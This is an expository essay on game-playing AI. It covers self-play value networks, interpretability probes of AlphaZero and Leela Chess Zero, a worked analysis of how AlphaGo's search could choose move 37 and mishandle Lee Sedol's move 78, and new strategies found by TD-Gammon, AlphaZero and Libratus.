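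A value network's estimates depend on how well the self-play policy plays. If a group of stones can survive only through ten exact moves, and the policy finds them half the time, the network will learn that the group is in serious danger, even though it is safe for a player who always finds them. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol reduced this problem by training its value network on fast games that the full program, with search, played against itself. Its developers repeated this several times, so that each new network learned from stronger play.

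The estimates also depend on the rules used in training. AlphaGo's value network learned with a komi of 7.5, while many games between people use 6.5. In the position from the Go paper by Wu and colleagues, lowering the komi from 7.5 to 6.5 raises Black's estimated chance of winning from 34% to 42%. The one-point difference seldom changes who wins, but Wu and colleagues cite the program DeepZenGo's loss to Mi Yuting, one of the world's top players, as a case where it did.

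Even under the same rules, two training runs can end up with opposite preferences. DeepMind followed AlphaGo Zero with AlphaZero, which used nearly the same method to learn chess and shogi as well as Go. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) compares four chess runs that differed only in their random starting point. In one well-known Ruy Lopez position, two of the networks gave a knight move a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a pawn move nearly as high a probability. Chess theory considers the two moves about equally good. A self-play network's strong preference for one move can therefore be an accident of its training, and is weak evidence that the alternative is worse.

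A network's predictions also don't always reveal causes, because a feature can predict winning without contributing to it. For example, players who have just captured a large group might often add a quiet defensive stone nearby. That stone would appear in many winning positions, although the capture won the games. A network that relied on the stone would overrate a position where someone had played it without capturing anything. Random moves provide some protection, since they occasionally put such a stone on the board without the capture. Continued self-play provides more, because a program that starts to play the useless move will lose games with it, and those losses enter the next round of training.

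Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, show how easily such false explanations arise. They asked language models to write short programs that detect a feature of a position, and tested whether the feature was present after a strong move and absent after a weaker one. In one chess example, a black pawn was on d6 in every position that followed the strong move and in none that followed the weaker one. Press and Golubev then replaced a later move in the strong line with a poor one that lost the advantage. The pawn was still on d6, so it could not explain the advantage.

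They scored each feature by its lowest accuracy across the three kinds of new positions. In chess, the average score was between 3% and 17% when the models proposed features without testing them, and between 17% and 30% when they could first test their proposals on 200,000 positions. The same procedure reached 31% in Go, where the positions were evaluated by KataGo, a strong program that learned by self-play. Its more useful features included rough counts of territory and of stones in danger of capture. Any Go player would recognise these ideas, and they account for only part of what KataGo's evaluation distinguishes.

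### Do the links hold in human games?

Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero with a network trained on human games. The human-trained network was slightly better at predicting professional moves but played worse, so learning which moves people choose is evidently a poor substitute for learning which moves win.

The ranking was reversed when the networks predicted the *results* of professional games. The self-play network had an error of 0.177 and the human-trained network 0.207, where a constant guess of 50% would score 0.25. (One sentence in the main text of the paper's preprint swaps the two, but these figures come from its table of results.) AlphaGo Zero was trained without human games, so the links it learned between positions and results must also hold to a considerable extent in games between people.

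The comparison is not quite even. The human-trained network learned from amateur games and had an error of only 0.185 on new games from that source, so some of its error on professional games came from the change in the level of play. Its training also gave very little weight to game results. Still, the self-play network did strikingly well at predicting games between players it had never observed.

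### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

None of these tests shows which links a network has learned. McGrath and colleagues looked for them in AlphaZero's chess network. Chess suits this search because programmers have already written many human concepts as code. The conventional chess program Stockfish 8, for example, contains formulas for king safety and for how freely the pieces can move. McGrath and colleagues used these formulas and added 116 concepts of their own.

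Their main tool is the *linear probe*. Each of the network's 20 main layers turns a position into 16,384 numbers, called activations. For one layer and one concept, the probe is the formula

$$\hat{c}(s) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}(s) + b$$

where **z** is the list of activations, and training chooses **w** and b so that the result comes close to the concept's true value. A penalty keeps most of the weights in **w** at zero. The probe has to stay this simple because a more powerful one could work out the concept for itself, even if the network had not. McGrath and colleagues trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games, tested it on 30,000 others, and repeated this for every layer at many stages of AlphaZero's training. As a control, they also ran probes on the raw board and on random numbers in place of a concept.

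Many concepts were easy to read out of AlphaZero's network, even though it had learned entirely from self-play. Many became much easier to read at around 32,000 of the million training steps, and by 64,000 steps, probes on the middle layers could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. An opponent's threat of immediate checkmate became easier to read from layer to layer, which suggests that the network looks ahead a little even without any search.

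McGrath and colleagues also asked which concepts best predicted the network's value estimates. *Material*, the balance of pieces on the board, came first, from about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter at around 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those in beginners' books.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, provided a more independent check. Before seeing these results, he examined games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version from 16,000 steps lost to the one from 32,000 because it misjudged material, and that the next improvement came mainly from better evaluation of king safety. The statistical analysis found the same order.

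Some concepts, especially those about pawns, remained hard to find. Others were easy to read in the early layers but harder to read in later ones, perhaps because the network had used them for an intermediate calculation. When a probe fails, the network may lack the concept or may store it in a form that a simple formula cannot read.

A successful probe can also mislead. McGrath and colleagues point out that it shows only that some activations correlate with a concept. The activations may represent something else that usually accompanies the concept, or the network may not use the information when it chooses a move.

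Evidence from Go supports the same conclusion but is more limited. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents maps of which parts of the board most influence a network's calculations at a chosen point. One map highlights stones across the board that survived to the end of the game, and another highlights the stones involved in a ladder. These maps come from just two games, which the researchers selected for their patterns. Other researchers have used the activations of Go networks to predict which technical terms human commentators would use. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) cautions that a model can contain information about a concept without applying it properly.

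### When a usually sound habit is wrong

Researchers can test whether a network uses a concept by changing its activations and seeing whether its moves change. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) did this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. They first fed the activations after each of the network's 15 layers straight into the final step that produces move probabilities, to see which move the network would have chosen at that stage.

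In many chess puzzles, a middle layer of the network favoured the winning move, but the final output favoured another. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such cases. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. They then shifted the activations in a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This change recovered the right move in 72% of the cases. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

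Because Sandmann and colleagues intervened, their result is evidence that a bias toward safe play caused the winning moves to be suppressed. The bias probably reflects a real correlation in Leela's training games, where giving up a piece seldom helps. The puzzles are unusual positions in which giving up a piece does help.

The value output made this error much less often. In 97% of the cases, it rated the position after the winning move above the position after the network's top-ranked move. It had the advantage of evaluating the board one move later, but a search uses it in the same way. Sandmann and colleagues also tested these puzzles with the search used in Leela's training, and on average 93% of its simulations went to the winning move. A network's top-ranked move can therefore be wrong even when its value estimates contain enough information to correct it.

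### Looking for concepts without names

A probe can only find a concept that somebody has already defined, so it cannot find a link that everyone has missed. McGrath and colleagues therefore also split the activations of each layer into 36 recurring patterns, without specifying what they should represent. Some were easy to interpret, such as one that corresponded to the number of the opponent's pieces that could move to each square. Most of the patterns in the later layers, where the network combines information from the whole board, remained unexplained.

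Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack. They compared its games with human games and found features that appeared only in AlphaZero's play. They then extracted candidate concepts from the network's activations and kept those that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones and that a second AI system could learn. The second requirement helps to exclude noise. They later showed four grandmasters the remaining concepts.

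## How AlphaGo came to choose move 37

AlphaGo's networks are as hard to interpret as AlphaZero's, but Silver and colleagues published the search procedure that turned the networks' outputs into moves. This procedure explains much of how AlphaGo could choose a move that, by its own model of human play, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing.

### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

AlphaGo played black in the second game. After 36 moves, Lee had a single white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, in a largely open part of the board. AlphaGo placed its next stone diagonally next to it, on the side nearer the centre. Go players call this a *shoulder hit* and use it to limit the influence of an opponent's stone. Typically, both players then extend in parallel, which gives territory to the player nearer the edge and a wall of stones facing the centre to the other.

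A shoulder hit on a higher line gives the opponent more space along the edge in exchange for the wall. After a shoulder hit on the fourth line, the opponent extends along the third, and each new stone has two points between it and the edge. If the hit is on the fifth line, the opponent extends along the fourth and gets three points per stone, which players had long considered too much to give away. In an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, says that Go players learn from a very young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line.

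The timing was odd too. According to a Wired report quoted in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016), AlphaGo abandoned a group of stones in the lower half of the board to play move 37 elsewhere. The commentators could not judge whether the move was good.

Silver recalls that some players suspected that the operator, who placed the stones for the program, had made a mistake. Others thought the move was a glitch, according to Quartz's *It's not a human move*. Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, said, "I've never seen a human play this move." According to a participant in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37*, the commentators first took the move for a misclick during the broadcast, then said they did not understand it, then said it was known to be bad, and finally accepted it.

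AlphaGo's developers did not know why it had played move 37 either. Marc Lanctot, who worked on the program, told Dharna and colleagues that he watched the game in DeepMind's London office, where Lucas Baker, a colleague who knew both Go and the software, was explaining the moves. Move 37 surprised Baker, and he paused before trying to work out the reason for it. The group spent the next hour or two guessing at AlphaGo's strategy.

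Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying, according to Dean, though other accounts say 15. Lee later said that until this move, AlphaGo had seemed to be a program based on probability calculation. AlphaGo used probability calculations to choose move 37, as it did for its other moves.

### What "1 in 10,000" measures

Google, which owns DeepMind, says in its account of the match that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. The figure comes from DeepMind's own data, and Dean says it came from the imitation policy. Given the position after move 36, the policy assigned a probability of about 0.0001 to the point where AlphaGo played.

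The number estimates how likely a human player was to make the move, not how likely AlphaGo was to win. It also differs from the chance that AlphaGo would play the move, because the program did not choose its moves by imitating people.

The network estimated how likely a human was to play move 37 by generalising from other positions, because this one was almost certainly new. It had learned from games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the online server KGS, who are strong but mostly well below Lee's level. The estimate therefore describes what a strong online player would do, and a top professional might have been more or less likely to consider the move.

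Developers can test such estimates in bulk by checking whether people play moves rated at 1 in 10,000 about that often. A million test positions would provide enough data, since they contain hundreds of millions of legal moves, most of them very unlikely. Even if the estimates are right on average, the estimate for a particular move could be wrong by a large factor. Google gives the same figure for Lee's most famous move of the match, move 78 of the fourth game, which suggests that both figures are rounded to the nearest power of ten.

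AlphaGo's search used the imitation policy to decide which moves to examine, so the probability that policy gave move 37 mattered during the game, however well it matched what human players would do.

### The version that played Lee

DeepMind described the search in a paper about the version that beat Fan Hui, but published few details of the version that beat Lee. Silver and colleagues later compared the program's main versions, which they distinguish by opponent or by name.

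| Version | Known for | Training | Evaluation during search | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against Fan Hui, October 2015 | Human games, then self-play by the policy network | Value network and rollouts | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Human games, then self-play by the whole program for the value network | Value network and rollouts | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
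| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 against professionals online, January 2017 | Human games, then AlphaGo Zero's method | Combined network and rollouts | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, 2017 | Self-play only | Combined network | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

According to the 2017 paper, the version of AlphaGo that played Lee in Seoul ran on 48 TPUs, which are chips that Google designed for neural networks. Accounts of the match often give 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs instead, but those figures are for the largest configuration tested in the 2016 paper.

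AlphaGo Lee had larger networks than AlphaGo Fan, and DeepMind trained them for longer. Faster chips also let it evaluate more positions in the same time. Most important for move 37, AlphaGo Lee's value network learned from games the full program played using search, so it could learn how positions turn out when both sides find tactics that the policy network alone would miss.

The rating gap of almost 600 points implies AlphaGo Lee would win about 97% of its games against AlphaGo Fan. Silver and colleagues say the two versions were otherwise similar in most respects, so the published search is a reasonable guide to how AlphaGo Lee worked, though its exact settings may have changed.

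### How the search chooses a move

The search builds a tree whose root is the current board position, and each branch is a move that leads to another position. For every move *a* in a position *s*, the program stores three numbers. N(s,a) is how many simulations have gone through the move, and Q(s,a) is their average result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(s,a) is the move's prior probability from the imitation policy.

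Each simulation has four stages.

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of Q + U until it reaches the edge of the tree. U is a bonus for moves that are promising or little explored:

$$U(s,a) = c \, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

2. **Expansion.** Once enough simulations have gone through a move, the program adds the position it leads to, and the imitation policy supplies priors for the moves available there. In AlphaGo Fan the threshold started at 40 simulations and varied with the load on the GPUs.
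3. **Evaluation.** The value network estimates the result from the position at the edge of the tree. The program also plays one rollout, a fast simulated game from that position to the end. It then mixes the network's estimate v with the rollout's result z, which is +1 or −1:

$$V = (1 - \lambda)\,v + \lambda z, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

4. **Backup.** The program goes back along the path, adds 1 to N for each move and updates each Q with the new result. Because the players alternate, a good result for one counts as a bad result for the other.

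When the time for the move runs out, the program plays the root move with the most simulations. Choosing the move with the highest Q would be riskier, since a move simulated only once may have a high average only because of one lucky rollout. If the move with the most simulations is not the one with the highest Q, the match version of AlphaGo Fan searches for longer.

In the formula for U, the sum in the numerator counts all simulations from the position, so a move's bonus keeps growing while the program examines other moves. The denominator counts simulations of the move itself, so the bonus shrinks quickly once the program starts to try that move. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

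The rollouts use a much simpler policy than the main search. It matches small patterns of stones and predicts the human move only 24% of the time, but it takes 2 microseconds per move instead of the imitation policy's 3 milliseconds. Although crude, the rollouts play out fights that the value network evaluates from a single position. In a tournament between variants of the program on a single machine, Silver and colleagues measured a rating of 2,177 with the value network alone, 2,416 with rollouts alone and 2,890 with both.

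Another variant kept the value network and the rollouts but took its priors from a simple pattern-matching policy instead of the imitation policy. Its rating was 2,077, more than 800 points below the full program's. The imitation policy therefore contributed greatly to AlphaGo's strength by steering the search away from moves that strong players would reject. Move 37 was one of those moves, so AlphaGo could choose it only if the search results outweighed the imitation policy's low prior.

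### How an unlikely move can win the search

The following worked example illustrates what this takes, but does not reconstruct the search in Seoul. The constant c = 5 is AlphaGo Fan's published setting, and all the other numbers are invented except the prior of 0.0001.

Suppose that AlphaGo has a favourite move with a prior of 0.5 and an average result Q of 0.10, which corresponds to a 55% chance of winning. The unlikely move has a prior of 0.0001. Assume that the search scores untried moves as Q = 0, an even game, and that almost all of the N simulations so far have gone to the favourite. The two scores, Q + U, are then

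$$\text{unlikely: } 0.0005\sqrt{N} \qquad\qquad \text{favourite: } 0.10 + \frac{2.5\sqrt{N}}{1+N}$$

After 10,000 simulations, the unlikely move scores 0.05 and the favourite 0.125, so the search continues with the favourite. It first tries the unlikely move after roughly 50,000 simulations, when both scores are about 0.111. Silver and colleagues report about 1,000 rollouts a second for each processor thread, and the single-machine version used 40 threads, so 50,000 simulations would take little more than a second.

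The higher the favourite's average value, the longer the wait. If that average were 0.30 instead of 0.10, the first try would come only after about 370,000 simulations. A program therefore tries strange moves earlier when it rates all its usual moves as losing than when it is comfortably ahead.

The first results determine what the search does next. Suppose the value network rates the position after the unlikely move at 0.30. If AlphaGo also wins the rollout, the mixed evaluation is 0.65, far above the favourite's score. The search returns to the move immediately and keeps returning as long as the move's average stays above about 0.11. After a few thousand simulations of the move, the bonus adds less than 0.001, which is too little to matter. The favourite already has 50,000 simulations, so the move needs roughly another 50,000 to become the most visited.

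If AlphaGo loses the rollout, the evaluation is −0.35 with the same value network. The favourite then stays ahead until about 3.3 million total simulations, when the search tries the unlikely move a second time. One rollout, a fast game between two weak players, can therefore delay finding a good move by more than a minute on a single machine.

The real program had some protection against such bad luck. It kept the part of the search tree below the moves actually played, along with its statistics, and continued to search while the opponent was thinking. A position therefore often had many simulations behind it before AlphaGo's clock started. The program also spread its search threads across different moves. While one thread explored a line, the program temporarily recorded three extra losses for that line, which steered the other threads elsewhere.

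### Did AlphaGo flatten the priors?

The example puts the imitation policy's probability directly into the formula, but AlphaGo Fan adjusted it first. Silver and colleagues write the prior as p^β and describe β as a "softmax temperature" of 0.67. A temperature is a setting that makes a list of probabilities more even or more uneven, and their description can be read in two ways that have opposite effects.

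If β is an exponent, as the notation suggests, the adjustment makes the priors more even. A probability of 0.0001 becomes about 0.002, and 0.5 becomes about 0.63. The program then has to rescale the priors so that they add up to 1. If this halves every prior, the unlikely move ends up with about 0.001 and the favourite with 0.31, and the program first tries the unlikely move after about 900 simulations instead of 50,000. After an unlucky first rollout, it would try the move again at about 31,000 simulations instead of 3.3 million.

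In most machine learning papers, however, the network's raw outputs are divided by a temperature before they are converted into probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes the probabilities more uneven. A temperature of 0.67 is equivalent to raising each probability to the power of 1/0.67, or about 1.5, which turns 0.0001 into about 0.000001. The results are then rescaled to sum to 1. If the rescaling doubles every value, the search would first try move 37 after nearly 90 million simulations, which would take a single machine more than half an hour.

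The first reading is more plausible because it matches the formula as printed and fits Silver and colleagues' presumption that AlphaGo benefited from considering varied moves. Under the second reading, AlphaGo could hardly have examined a move with a probability of 0.0001 unless its usual moves looked bad. If the first reading is right and AlphaGo Lee had similar settings, the low prior was a much smaller obstacle than the figure of 1 in 10,000 suggests, and the search probably examined move 37 within a fraction of a second. Being chosen was harder, because the move needed more simulations than any other.

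### Where the high value came from

In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey (2017) argues that the move must have had a very high Q to make up for its low prior. Q combines the value network's estimates with rollout results. Because DeepMind trained the rollout policy on human moves, Bailey concludes that the high value must have come from the value network, and so from self-play.

The first step is sound, except that Q only had to stay above the Q of the alternatives for long enough, and did not have to be very high. The second step is weaker. The rollout policy imitates people, but the rules of Go decide who wins each rollout, and human-like play can win from a position that people would not have created. Rollouts could therefore have favoured move 37 too.

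Silver and colleagues published search data for one position from an informal game against Fan Hui, giving the average results of each move separately for the value network and for the rollouts. The same data for move 37 would show which of the two rated it higher.

Bailey wrote before DeepMind had described the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol. That version's value network reflected much stronger play than the rollouts did, which makes it more likely that self-play had a large role.

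Bailey also suggests that self-play might never have explored moves like this one, so the program would not have learned their value. But the value network did not need to have seen a fifth-line shoulder hit in a similar position. The search follows a move many turns ahead and evaluates the resulting positions, which may look quite ordinary. If the network rates them as good for Black, the search passes that value back to the first move in the line. AlphaGo may have learned from self-play what a good centre looks like, and found only during the game that an unusual move would produce one.

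The published evidence does not show whether the value network rated the position highly immediately after move 37 or only once AlphaGo had searched twenty moves ahead. In the first case, AlphaGo had learned something general about shoulder hits, while in the second, the discovery may have applied mainly to this one position.

### Would AlphaGo play it again?

Bailey answers no to the question in the title, for two reasons. A second AlphaGo, trained from scratch, would have played different games against itself and produced different networks. Even the same AlphaGo might have chosen another move given the same position again, because its search involves chance.

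The second reason holds, although not quite in the way Bailey describes. In the published version, the search always follows the move with the highest Q + U, whereas Bailey thinks it picks moves to examine at random, according to the policy's probabilities. Chance affects the search in other ways. The rollout policy picks its moves at random, and in the worked example a single rollout made the difference between 50,000 simulations and 3.3 million. The program also randomly rotates or reflects the board before each use of a network, which slightly changes the output, so even the prior of move 37 could vary from one search to the next. With many threads running, small differences in timing also change the order in which results arrive.

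If move 37's average result was clearly the highest, nearly every search would find it given enough time, but luck could decide the choice if another move was almost as good.

A later program's analysis suggests that move 37 was not a fluke. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reviews the game with KataGo, which is much stronger than AlphaGo Lee was. KataGo would have played one other move and waited for the reply, then played the same shoulder hit, which strong human players would almost never choose. DeepMind had no part in KataGo's training, and KataGo's networks did not start from human games, so the two programs arrived at the move through different training.

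KataGo and AlphaGo could agree partly because they share a bias, since KataGo's developers built on the methods of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. KataGo also prefers a different move order, so it rates move 37 as slightly premature. AI Sensei does not report how much worse the other moves were.

### Did the move decide the game?

Silver says that move 37 formed a pattern in the middle of the board that ended up winning the game, and Hassabis gives a similar account. Both spoke after AlphaGo had won. During the game, the outcome was unclear for hours. American Go E-Journal reports that professional commentators could not tell which player was ahead, but Hassabis says AlphaGo was confident of victory from about the middle of the game. Lee, however, is quoted by Motherboard as saying afterward that he never had the upper hand and that none of AlphaGo's moves had seemed unreasonable.

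If Lee is right, AlphaGo won through a long series of good moves, and move 37 may have been only the most memorable. AlphaGo made more than a hundred of the game's 211 moves, and small gains on many of them could have helped it as much as one very strong move.

A program's evaluation also can't show that a move won a game in the usual sense, because AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning before move 37 was already based on it playing well from then on. If the estimate is accurate, the best move leaves it unchanged and any other move lowers it. The importance of move 37 is therefore the difference between the chance of winning after it and the chance after the next-best move. Playing many games from the position after each move and comparing the results would show this difference.

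Even without such a comparison, move 37 was clearly rare, and KataGo's choice of it is good evidence that it was at least as strong as the moves people would have played. The claim that it decided the game rests on the developers' recollections and on how the stone fitted into the later fighting.

### Move 78

Three days after move 37, AlphaGo lost a game because of a move by Lee Sedol that had the same estimated probability as move 37. A commenter in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread from the second game, relays a developer's statement that DeepMind used the same version throughout the match. If so, AlphaGo was using the same networks when it chose move 37 and when it lost.

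Lee had lost the first three games. In the fourth, he let AlphaGo build a large framework of black stones in the centre while he took territory elsewhere, and then tried to break into it. The professional player Michael Redmond told American Go E-Journal that Lee had been trying this strategy since the second game without success. According to Go Magic's *The Story of AlphaGo*, AlphaGo was ahead by about ten points, normally a comfortable lead at this level, when Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones. According to the London Review of Books (2016), the move soon became known as the "Touch of God" and had probably become the most talked-about move in the history of Go.

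AlphaGo had to find an unlikely move of its own to play move 37, whereas in game four it had to foresee an unlikely reply, Lee Sedol's wedge at move 78. The imitation policy supplied the priors for both players' moves, so when AlphaGo searched its options earlier in that game, it gave the wedge a prior of about 0.0001.

A reply is harder to find than a move at the root because only some simulations reach the position where it can be played. If AlphaGo ran a million simulations, for example, only 100,000 might reach the position before the wedge. White was behind, so an untried move, which the search scored as even, would have looked better than White's usual replies, and the search may have tried the wedge early. But one try would have revealed little, because the wedge worked only when followed by a series of accurate moves. Until the search had explored those moves, the wedge probably looked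 no better than other replies.

When several moves have the same average result, the formula for U divides the simulations among them roughly in proportion to their priors. The wedge would then get about 10 of the 100,000 simulations, below the threshold of 40 for adding the next position to the tree, so the search would never have compared Black's answers to it. Even if the program flattened the priors and gave the wedge 100 simulations, they could not have covered much of a complicated fight.

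This explains why AlphaGo did not prepare for the wedge, but it does not fully explain why it lost. Once Lee had played the wedge, its low prior probability no longer mattered, and AlphaGo could devote a whole search to the reply. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), DeepMind's log of the match, identifies that reply, move 79, as the mistake. Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that the value network's estimate was still about 70% at move 79 and fell sharply only around move 87. The evaluation was therefore badly wrong for about eight moves, even with the wedge on the board. The priors may have contributed here too, if White's best follow-up moves were also ones that people seldom play. But an accurate value network would have given AlphaGo a lower chance of winning without needing such a deep search.

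Hurley reports that Silver cancelled the team's sightseeing the next day so they could look for a bug, but they found none. Ioannis Antonoglou, a teammate, said that the bug was Lee's ingenious move. The program had worked as designed. Its search saved time by neglecting moves people rarely make, which usually helped but contributed to the loss in this game.

Lee Sedol's wedge at move 78 was less powerful than its reputation. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) found that KataGo, in AlphaGo's position, would keep a comfortable lead after it. DeepMind estimated that move 78 was as rare as move 37, but it won because AlphaGo answered it badly, whereas a stronger program chose move 37 itself three years later.

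Nobody could have distinguished the two cases by the probability alone. In the fifth game, AlphaGo again surprised its developers with an early move, and it won after 280 moves. Hassabis wrote that the move had looked like a mistake but could have been a creative and effective new one.

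## New strategies found in other games

Gerald Tesauro developed TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by self-play, at IBM. More than twenty years before move 37, backgammon players tried a strategy it had found in their own tournaments. This was a better test than move 37 received, because a single game of Go is weak evidence that a strange move was good.

### The opening that backgammon players abandoned

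In backgammon, two players roll dice and move their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that for thirty years, nearly all experts who opened with a 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 used the 1 for slotting, which meant moving a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, where it stood alone. The opponent can hit that checker with 15 of the 36 possible rolls, but if it isn't hit, the player can usually bring up a second checker and hold a valuable blocking point. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to split its two rearmost checkers by moving one of them forward. A checker hit there loses almost no ground, because it has barely left the start.

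TD-Gammon looked only a move or two ahead and relied on its network's estimate of the outcome. It couldn't search much further because backgammon has 21 different dice rolls, each with about 20 legal moves, so every turn multiplies the possibilities by several hundred.

AlphaGo's value network learned only from final results, while TD-Gammon's network also learned during the game, from changes in its own estimates:

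$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{\,t-k}\,\frac{\partial Y_k}{\partial w}$$

Here w stands for the network's weights, Y_t is its estimate at step t, and α is a small constant. If the estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 60% after a roll, the rule raises the estimate for the position before the roll. It also raises the estimates for earlier positions, but by less, because the formula multiplies by λ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step back. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y_{t+1}.

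After 200,000 games of self-play, a network given only the raw board position was about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Stronger versions were also given some hand-designed features, and the last one trained on 1.5 million games.

In 1992, former world champion Bill Robertie published an article with TD-Gammon's analysis of the disputed opening. The program had played out both slotting and splitting many times with different dice rolls, and slotting did worse. A few top players tried splitting and won tournaments with it, and others followed. Tesauro writes that slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play by 1995.

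TD-Gammon corrected a human habit even though it was not yet as strong as the best human players. In late 1991 its first version lost 13 points over 51 games to Robertie and two other leading players, and a later version lost to Robertie by one point over 40 games.

TD-Gammon's analysis alone would not have been decisive, because the program played both sides and any blind spot would have affected the result. But the opening rolls come up all the time, and human results supported its analysis. The risk of a blind spot matters more in another of Tesauro's examples. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double four and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon's analysis rated a different play nearly a tenth of a point better. Most experts accepted this, but they had to trust the program because the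 position rarely comes up in tournaments.

### AlphaZero's sacrifices

Chess programs were already far stronger than people when AlphaZero appeared in 2017, so its main opponent was another program. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reports a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. It had trained for about nine hours on 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats, while 5,000 of Google's TPU chips generated games.

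AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish 60 million, a difference that helps explain AlphaZero's style. The Stockfish of that time scored positions with formulas that people had written and tuned. Giving up a knight immediately lowered its score by about three pawns, so Stockfish would do it only if its search found a way to win the material back or if other terms in the formula made up for the loss. AlphaZero's network learned from the results of whole games. If an opponent with badly placed pieces tends to lose forty moves later, the network can learn to value that advantage directly, without finding the winning line.

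In several chess games, AlphaZero gave up pieces for a long-term advantage. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who analysed the games for DeepMind, also pointed out that it often advanced a pawn on the edge of the board towards the enemy king. The pawn takes squares away from the king and can cause problems for the rest of the game.

Strong players knew both ideas long before AlphaZero. The novelty was how often and how early in the game it used them. The evidence that the ideas were good is indirect. Silver and colleagues devote one sentence to the sacrifices, and do not compare results with and without them or discuss whether people adopted either idea. The match shows that AlphaZero was the better player, but its advantage could have come from hundreds of less noticeable decisions.

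AlphaZero found the common human chess openings by itself and played them often during training, much as AlphaGo Zero had found known corner sequences in Go. In shogi (Japanese chess), it often played one of the two most popular human openings but rarely played the other, deviating from it on the first move.

### Very large bets in poker

Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so they must sometimes bet with weak hands to keep their bets from revealing what they hold. In January 2017, a program called Libratus beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. Over 20 days and 120,000 hands, it won an average of 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands. A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand.

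Noam Brown, who developed Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, says in an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues that its most surprising behavior was making very large bets. With $100 in the pot, people usually bet between $25 and $100, or perhaps $150 if they felt adventurous, but Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Professionals associated such *overbets* with bad players, who go all in for no good reason.

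A simplified example shows why overbets can work. Suppose there is $100 in the pot before the last bet. Ann has an unbeatable hand a quarter of the time and a worthless one otherwise, while Bob always has a middling hand that beats only a bluff. If Ann bets b dollars and Bob calls, he wins 100 + b against a bluff and loses b against the strong hand. Calling and folding are equally good for him when the share of bluffs among Ann's bets is

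$$x = \frac{b}{100 + 2b}$$

For a $100 bet, x is one third, so Ann can bluff on 12.5% of all deals in addition to betting on the 25% where she has the strong hand. For a $1,000 bet, x is 48% and she can bluff on about 22.7% of deals. Since Bob does no better by calling than by folding, Ann's average winnings are the same as if he always folded. She makes $37.50 per deal with the small bet and about $47.70 with the large one.

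If she never bluffs, Bob folds every time and she makes only $25. If she bluffs too often, he calls every time and profits. Overbetting therefore requires bluffing about as often as the situation calls for, which bad players fail to do. It also works only when Bob is unlikely to hold the unbeatable hand himself, because otherwise she risks losing a huge bet.

Dharna and colleagues call Libratus a neural-network-based agent, but this appears to be a mistake. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes a method that stores its strategy in tables, more like Michie's matchboxes than AlphaGo. It contrasts Libratus with DeepStack, another poker program of the time, which used a neural network to estimate values.

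Libratus computed its basic strategy by playing simulated hands against itself. For every action in every situation, it kept a running total called *regret*, which measures how much better the action would have done than the program's average choice:

$$R(a) \leftarrow R(a) + v(a) - \sum_{a'} \sigma(a')\,v(a')$$

The value v(a) is what action a would have won, and σ(a′) is the probability of choosing action a′. Suppose Libratus chooses with equal probability between folding, calling and raising, which would have won 0, 50 and −20 chips. The average is 10, so their regrets change by −10, +40 and −30. When the same situation comes up again, Libratus is more likely to call.

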